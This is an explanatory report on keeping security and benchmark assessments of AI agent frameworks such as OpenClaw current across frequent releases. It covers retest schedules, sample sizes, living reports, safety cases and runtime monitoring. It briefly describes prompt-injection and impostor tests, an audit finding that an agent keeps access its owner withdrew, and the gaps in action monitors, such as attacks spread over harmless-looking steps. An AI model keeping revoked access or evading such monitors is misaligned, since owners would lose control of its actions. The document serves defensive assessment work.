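Releasing less often doesn't help if the amount of change stays the same. OpenClaw went nearly seven weeks without a release, then released all the accumulated changes in version 2.0. Extended-stable lines are easier to assess because the maintainers hold new features back until the next line.

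OpenClaw's *Versioned state, guarded upgrades* explains that if the updater can't verify the exact extended-stable package, it stops with an error instead of installing the latest ordinary release. An older version won't open a database from a newer one, so an owner who may want to go back needs a backup from before the update.

OpenClaw also publishes a *Maturity scorecard* to help users choose which features to rely on. It divides the product into 50 parts and rates the quality and completeness of each. The overall score of 68% is the average of 65% for quality and 71% for completeness. The part that covers security, logins and secrets gets 72% for quality. Long-term support doesn't closely follow the ratings. Telegram has full support with a quality score of 68%, while the macOS gateway has a higher rating but no long-term support.

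The ratings in OpenClaw's *Maturity scorecard* come from open bug reports, comparisons with similar products and the maintainers' judgement. Test coverage isn't part of the score. OpenClaw aims to cover more than 90% of its stable features with tests of the whole system, but the latest scorecard lists coverage as "Unscored". Earlier copies listed it as 1% (the plain-text version) and 6% (the version on OpenClaw's second documentation site). The scorecard is useful as the maintainers' opinion of their own product, but it can't replace a test.

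### Retesting what changed

Assessors who can't hold the software still can limit each new test to the findings that a release might have affected:

1. For each finding, list the files, settings and outside services that could change it.
2. When a release comes out, compare its code with the last tested version and look up the changed files in that list.
3. Repeat the tests for the affected findings. Carry the others over, with the number of the version on which someone last tested them.
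4. Repeat every test at a fixed interval, to catch changes that the list missed.

For OpenClaw, part of such a list could look like this:

| Finding | What could change it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor with the owner's display name can give orders | Messaging connections, identity checks | One message from a renamed account |
| An agent keeps access that its owner has withdrawn | Permission and session code | Withdraw access during a long task |
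| Share of prompt injections that succeed | Model, prompt, tools, approval rules, page format | Several hundred attacks |
| Resolve rate | Model, prompt, tools, context management, sampling settings | Several hundred tasks |

The second row comes from the Trail of Bits audit. According to ClawBeat, one lesson was that OpenClaw must recheck permissions during long tasks so that withdrawing access takes effect immediately. The first two tests take minutes and depend on code that few releases touch, while the last two are expensive and almost any release could affect them.

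The method therefore suits known flaws best. OpenAI describes one such system, which Trail of Bits built for Patch the Planet. It takes past CVE records, identifies the pattern behind each flaw, searches a project's code for similar ones, and passes the candidates through several AI judges before an engineer checks them. Trail of Bits says that the system took a day to build and that nearly all its results were worth attention. The same types of flaw often return within weeks in agent frameworks, so it would make sense to run such a search on every release.

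Human auditors can work this way too. Trail of Bits lists a May 2026 "Diff Review" of a blockchain product among its published reports. The title suggests that the auditors looked mainly at what had changed since an earlier version.

Retesting only after listed changes fails when the list is incomplete. Few people would have listed Qwen Code's default sampling settings as a risk to its resolve rate before the five-line change in version 0.5.1. A hosted model can also change without a release to prompt a test. If there are three releases a week and each has a 1% chance of altering a finding in a way the list misses, the chance that at least one has done so is about 12% after a month and 32% after a quarter. An organisation can use such an estimate to decide how often to run the full set of tests.

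Random test failures are another difficulty. OpenClaw's release policy lets maintainers rerun a test up to twice if it seems to have failed by chance, but they must use exactly the same code and keep the original failure on record. Code with a real fault that appears in half of all runs would still pass at least one of three attempts 87.5% of the time. An assessor who sees only the final pass would miss the fault, so the record of the first failure is worth reading.

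Under the same policy, the maintainers never delay a release for a known flaw in an outside library that OpenClaw uses, though they do for known malware. They list such flaws in the release's records and ship the repair later. A new stable version can therefore contain published vulnerabilities, so an assessor should check those records for each release.

### How many runs a retest needs

A benchmark needs many runs because chance alone moves the score by several points. Suppose a team runs an agent n times on each of two versions and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ between their resolve rates.

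1. If one result has variance σ², the average of n results has variance σ²/n. The difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/n, and its standard error is the square root of that.
2. At the usual 5% significance level, the team accepts a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
3. For the measured difference to pass that mark 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.
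4. Setting δ = 2.80 × √(2σ²/n) and solving for n gives n ≈ 15.7σ²/δ².

The variance, σ², depends on whether the team tests both versions on the same tasks. If it does, only the randomness of each run matters, and σ² is about 0.0615, as estimated from the repeated runs in the Qwen Code experiment. If it draws new tasks each time, differences in task difficulty add to the variance, and at a resolve rate of 30.5%, σ² is 0.305 × 0.695, or 0.212.

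| Difference to detect | Runs per version, fixed tasks | Runs per version, fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 333 |
| 5 points | about 390 | about 1,330 |
| 2.5 points | about 1,540 | about 5,330 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many runs. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran each Qwen Code version 100 times, enough to detect a 10-point change between two versions but not a 5-point one. Using a fixed set of tasks requires fewer runs, but the result applies only to those tasks, and developers may gradually tune the framework to them.

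Liu and Han's figures for Claude Code imply a price of about $1.66 per task with Claude Opus 5. At that price, looking for a 5-point change would cost:

| Tasks | One retest | Every week for a year | Every day for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $650 | $34,000 | $236,000 |
| Fresh | $2,200 | $115,000 | $806,000 |

These prices apply if the team keeps the old version's results and runs only the new version. If the provider may have changed the model since then, the team must also rerun the old version, which doubles the cost. Time is less of a problem. At ten minutes a run, 390 runs take 65 hours, so a team that tests daily needs three agents working at once, or ten if it uses fresh tasks.

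Detecting a change takes fewer runs when an agent's results are more consistent. In Liu and Han's experiment, repeated runs with Claude Opus 5 disagreed on only 6 of 135 tasks, which gives a variance of about 0.022. At that variance, detecting a 5-point change on fixed tasks would take about 140 runs and cost about $230. This estimate is based on only six disagreements, so a team should first measure the variance of its own test by repeating it with nothing changed.

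Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At the 5% significance level, a team that tests every week can expect two or three a year even if the framework never gets better or worse, and one that tests daily can expect about 18. Repeating the test before acting on an alarm removes most false alarms. The team should also compare each version with a fixed early one, as IPA tells developers of certified products to do. A loss of one point a week would be too small to detect by comparing one week with the next, but it would add up to 13 points in a quarter.

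### Running old versions on today's tests

When this year's result differs from last year's, an assessor can run last year's version of the software on this year's test to find out whether the software or the test is responsible. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old version blocked 90% of last year's attacks but blocks only 60% of this year's, while the new version blocks 80% of this year's. The software has improved by 20 percentage points on the same test, and the framework's score fell from 90% to 80% because the attacks became harder.

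Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, compared five versions of a program that checks each action an agent proposes and allows it, warns about it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The comparison used the current set of 300 test actions and held the correct answers constant. Version 0.2.0 gave the right verdict on 44.3% of the actions, version 0.3.0 on 94.0%, version 0.3.1 on 97.7%, and versions 0.4.0 and 0.5.0 both on 97.0%.

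On these figures, version 0.4.0 was no improvement, although it nearly doubled the number of rules and added a decoder for disguised commands. The 300 actions include few disguised commands, so they could hardly show a benefit from the decoder. On a second set of 630 actions, about 95 of them disguised, turning the decoder off in version 0.5.0 raised the share of missed attacks from 6.4% to 15.7%. Comparing versions can only reveal changes in the kinds of behaviour that the test includes.

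Yang built both the program and the tests, which makes the high scores less impressive. The scores for the last two versions were also measured with four rules that match invented web addresses in the test set. Without those rules, version 0.5.0 scores 95.0%. The text describes all five versions as tested on the current actions, but the table marks only version 0.2.0 that way. These problems are too small to explain the gain from version 0.2.0 to 0.3.0, but the small differences between later versions are not reliable.

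An old version with a known flaw can also serve as a positive control in security tests. An attack on that flaw should still succeed against the old version, so if it fails on both the old and new versions, the test itself may be broken. Kaur found that most published results lack such a control.

Testing an old version alongside the new one roughly doubles the cost of a test, and sometimes the old version won't run at all. OpenClaw keeps its published versions, but the model provider may have withdrawn the model that an old assessment used. Assessors should save a complete working copy of the configuration when they test it, including its settings and plugins, though they can't save a hosted model.

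Assessors can also save complete records of an agent's runs. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA tracks an agent's risks as the agent changes. AI attackers probe the agent in a sandbox, other models evaluate the results, developers add defences, and the team measures the same risks again. The researchers published 10,796 complete records of runs for NVIDIA's research assistant, AI-Q, including 2,596 security tests without defences and 2,600 with them.

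This experiment compares two configurations of one product, but the same procedure would work for two releases. Each record contains the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, so someone with a better scoring rule could rescore the old runs without paying for new ones. But the records can't show how the old software would have responded to a new attack.

### Living reports

A living report is an assessment that its authors keep correcting after publication. It begins with the fields of a bounded finding, such as the exact version and settings, and then gives each finding a status:

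- Open: the attack or fault still works on the latest version that anyone tested.
- Fixed: the maintainers name a version that contains a repair, but nobody has repeated the test on it.
- Retested: someone repeated the test on a named version and the problem was gone.
- Unknown: the framework has changed in a relevant place since the last test.

The difference between "fixed" and "retested" matters because about one fix in ten failed in Afonso and colleagues' study. When a release changes files listed under a finding, the finding's status should automatically change from "retested" to "unknown" until someone runs the test again. Readers can then see how much of the report is still supported.

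The report also needs a review date and conditions for withdrawal. Assessors might withdraw a benchmark score when the provider retires the model, or a clean security result when a new kind of attack succeeds against a similar agent. If the review date passes without a review, the report should carry a notice at the top so that readers don't mistake an abandoned report for a current one.

The *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026) already collects advisories from three public sources every hour and rebuilds its lists automatically. But one copy is dated 11 March 2026 and still includes the statement that the lists are updated hourly. Copies of a living report don't update with the original, so each one needs a date and a link to the original.

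The security company Snyk ties each record to a specific software version. Its page *openclaw@2026.3.28* lists the known flaws in that version and shows the number of the latest release beside them, so a reader can see that the page describes old software. At one point the latest release was 2026.5.2, then 12 hours old. Snyk follows published advisories, though, so it can't report whether a fix works or how the agent behaves.

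OpenClaw's releases come closer to a full record, because the project publishes test results with each one and ties them to the exact code. Under its rules, skipped tests don't count as passes, and maintainers who reuse an earlier result must keep its original details. The maturity scorecard lacks this kind of history, and for many parts of the product it lists the decision behind the score as "Unknown (not recorded)". The latest scorecard also doesn't explain why the 6% coverage figure no longer appears, which leaves anyone who cited it without a reason for the change.

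A similar method can keep safety cases current. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For an agent that reads customers' emails, the main claim might be that no stranger can make it send out private data. One supporting claim would be that the agent must ask before contacting a new address, and the evidence would be a test of the approval rules. If a release changes those rules, the old test result no longer supports that claim, so the main claim loses its support too. The owner would then have to repeat the test, or restrict the agent until the test is repeated.

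A safety case could use Srivastava's method to record which components each piece of evidence depends on, and AgentEval's approach to keep old judgements while flagging the outdated ones. Both are proposals, and keeping up with several releases a week would be a severe test for them. Writing its argument also takes skilled people much longer than updating a list of flaws, so a safety case makes most sense for agents that could do serious harm.

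### Continuous code review with AI

AI models can now read every change to a framework as developers make it, which is too much work for any team of human auditors. According to OpenAI, its researchers found five exploitable flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Developers fixed three of them within days of the faulty code being added. An annual audit would have left such flaws in place for months. The models also find old flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 23 years.

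Other results suggest that this isn't limited to a few projects. Ticong (2026) reports in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* that Anthropic's model found those issues in 25 projects, and that some were protections that had been turned off without anyone noticing. In the first week of Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits engineers found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects and proposed 64 changes, of which maintainers had accepted 37. The developers of aiohttp, a library for web programs, fixed eight reported flaws within hours, so a fixed list of those flaws would have been out of date the same day.

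Most of the effort goes into checking the reports. OpenAI acknowledges that its models produce many false ones, and Trail of Bits engineers checked every security issue by hand before sending it to a maintainer. Checking the 746 reports that OpenClaw had rejected by late April would have taken more than nine weeks of full-time work at half an hour each. OpenClaw mentions that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for bug reports in January after a flood of reports that sounded technical but described nothing exploitable.

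Trail of Bits found that removing duplicate reports is fairly easy, while recognising false ones and judging severity are harder. Without guidance, the models rated everything as critical. The biggest improvement came from project-specific documentation on which attacks matter and how to judge their severity, together with a file pointing AI models to it. OpenClaw's security policy has a similar purpose.

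A model that reads code can be manipulated by hidden instructions, so the scanner that Yang and colleagues built treats the code and tool descriptions it examines as untrusted. Code review can't measure how often an agent will follow instructions on a malicious web page, because that depends on how the model behaves when it runs. A review that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety unless the same reviewer has recently found deliberately planted flaws.

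### Monitoring agents in use

Monitoring covers the configuration people actually use, including its memory, plugins and current model. The owner records each tool call with the framework version and model name, and watches for blocked actions, unusual destinations and sudden increases in cost. The project's tests missed a 52% rise in token use in Qwen Code 0.1.5, which would have been visible on a heavy user's bill within days.

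Yang reports that, on 300 test actions, AgentTrust's rules alone missed 5.4% of the actions they should have blocked and wrongly questioned 2.3% of the safe ones. Adding a language model as a second judge cut the misses to 0.8%, but it raised false alarms to 9.0% and lengthened a typical check from 2 milliseconds to about 1.5 seconds.

Nearly all actions in daily use are harmless, so those rates would produce many false alarms. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one of them is dangerous, the rules alone would raise about 23 false alarms, and the version with the second judge about 90. People who receive 90 false alarms a day soon stop reading them. The stricter setting is therefore better suited to an agent that acts rarely but with serious consequences, such as one that makes payments.

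Monitoring can't replace testing, because it only shows how the agent handled what happened. A month without incidents may mean that nobody attacked. Yang's tests also used single actions, so they couldn't show whether the program detects an attack spread over several harmless-looking steps, which one of its components is supposed to do. Some monitors detect a problem only after the damage is done. Claude Code's users noticed the faults of spring 2026, but by the time Anthropic had dealt with all three, the first change had been in place for about a month and a half.

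*AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends combining automated scans, run at every deployment and on a schedule, with regular attacks by human testers. It also recommends keeping a record of findings and fixes, and using each round of attacks to create new monitoring rules. AWS sells tools for much of this work and gives no measurements of how well the combination performs.

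### A schedule for a small team

Suppose two people have about 15 hours a week between them to review a framework that ships a stable release every Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Staff at their organisation use the latest version the reviewers have checked, which is normally no more than a week old.

| When | Work | Staff time | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every release | Compare the code, update the status of each finding, repeat known attacks by script | 30 minutes | A few |
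| Every week | Run 50 fixed tasks twice, check affected findings and new advisories | 4 hours | 100 |
| Every month | Run the 50 tasks eight times (instead of that week's two) and 300 prompt injections, then reissue the report | 16 hours | 700 |
| Every quarter | Write new attacks, run them on an old version too, correct the list of files | 80 hours | 300 |

This comes to about 800 hours and 13,600 runs a year. At $1.66 each, the runs would cost about $22,600, and probably less, because reading a web page takes fewer tokens than fixing a hard bug. Running the full monthly set on every release would cost about $181,000.

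With the earlier variance estimate, the monthly benchmark has an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change from the previous month. The weekly benchmark, compared with the last monthly result, can detect a fall of about 8 points. If all 300 injections fail, the upper limit on the success rate for that kind of attack is 1% by the 3/n rule. About 13 releases come out between monthly tests, so some changes to the agent's behaviour will reach users before the team measures them.

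In a typical week, Monday's release might change only the Slack plugin and some documentation. The team repeats the attacks on the Slack connection and carries over the other findings. Wednesday's release rewrites part of the system prompt and adds a tool that sends email. That is a material change, so the team marks every finding about the agent's behaviour as unknown and starts the monthly tests early. The 700 runs take about 12 hours if ten agents work at once and each run takes ten minutes.

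Friday's release fixes a serious flaw that attackers already know about. It also contains Wednesday's changes, which the team may not have finished checking. If the framework has a long-term-support line, the team can install the fix from that line without getting the new tool. Otherwise, the team should confirm that the published attack works on the old version and fails on the new one, run a few ordinary tasks, and install the release that day with the email tool switched off. The report should state that the tests of the new prompt are incomplete.

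A team short of time or money should cut benchmark runs first, because resolve rates have changed slowly in most published comparisons. It should keep repeating known attacks, which takes little time or money and finds the failures that matter most. It should also check new advisories every day, even in weeks when it does no other testing.
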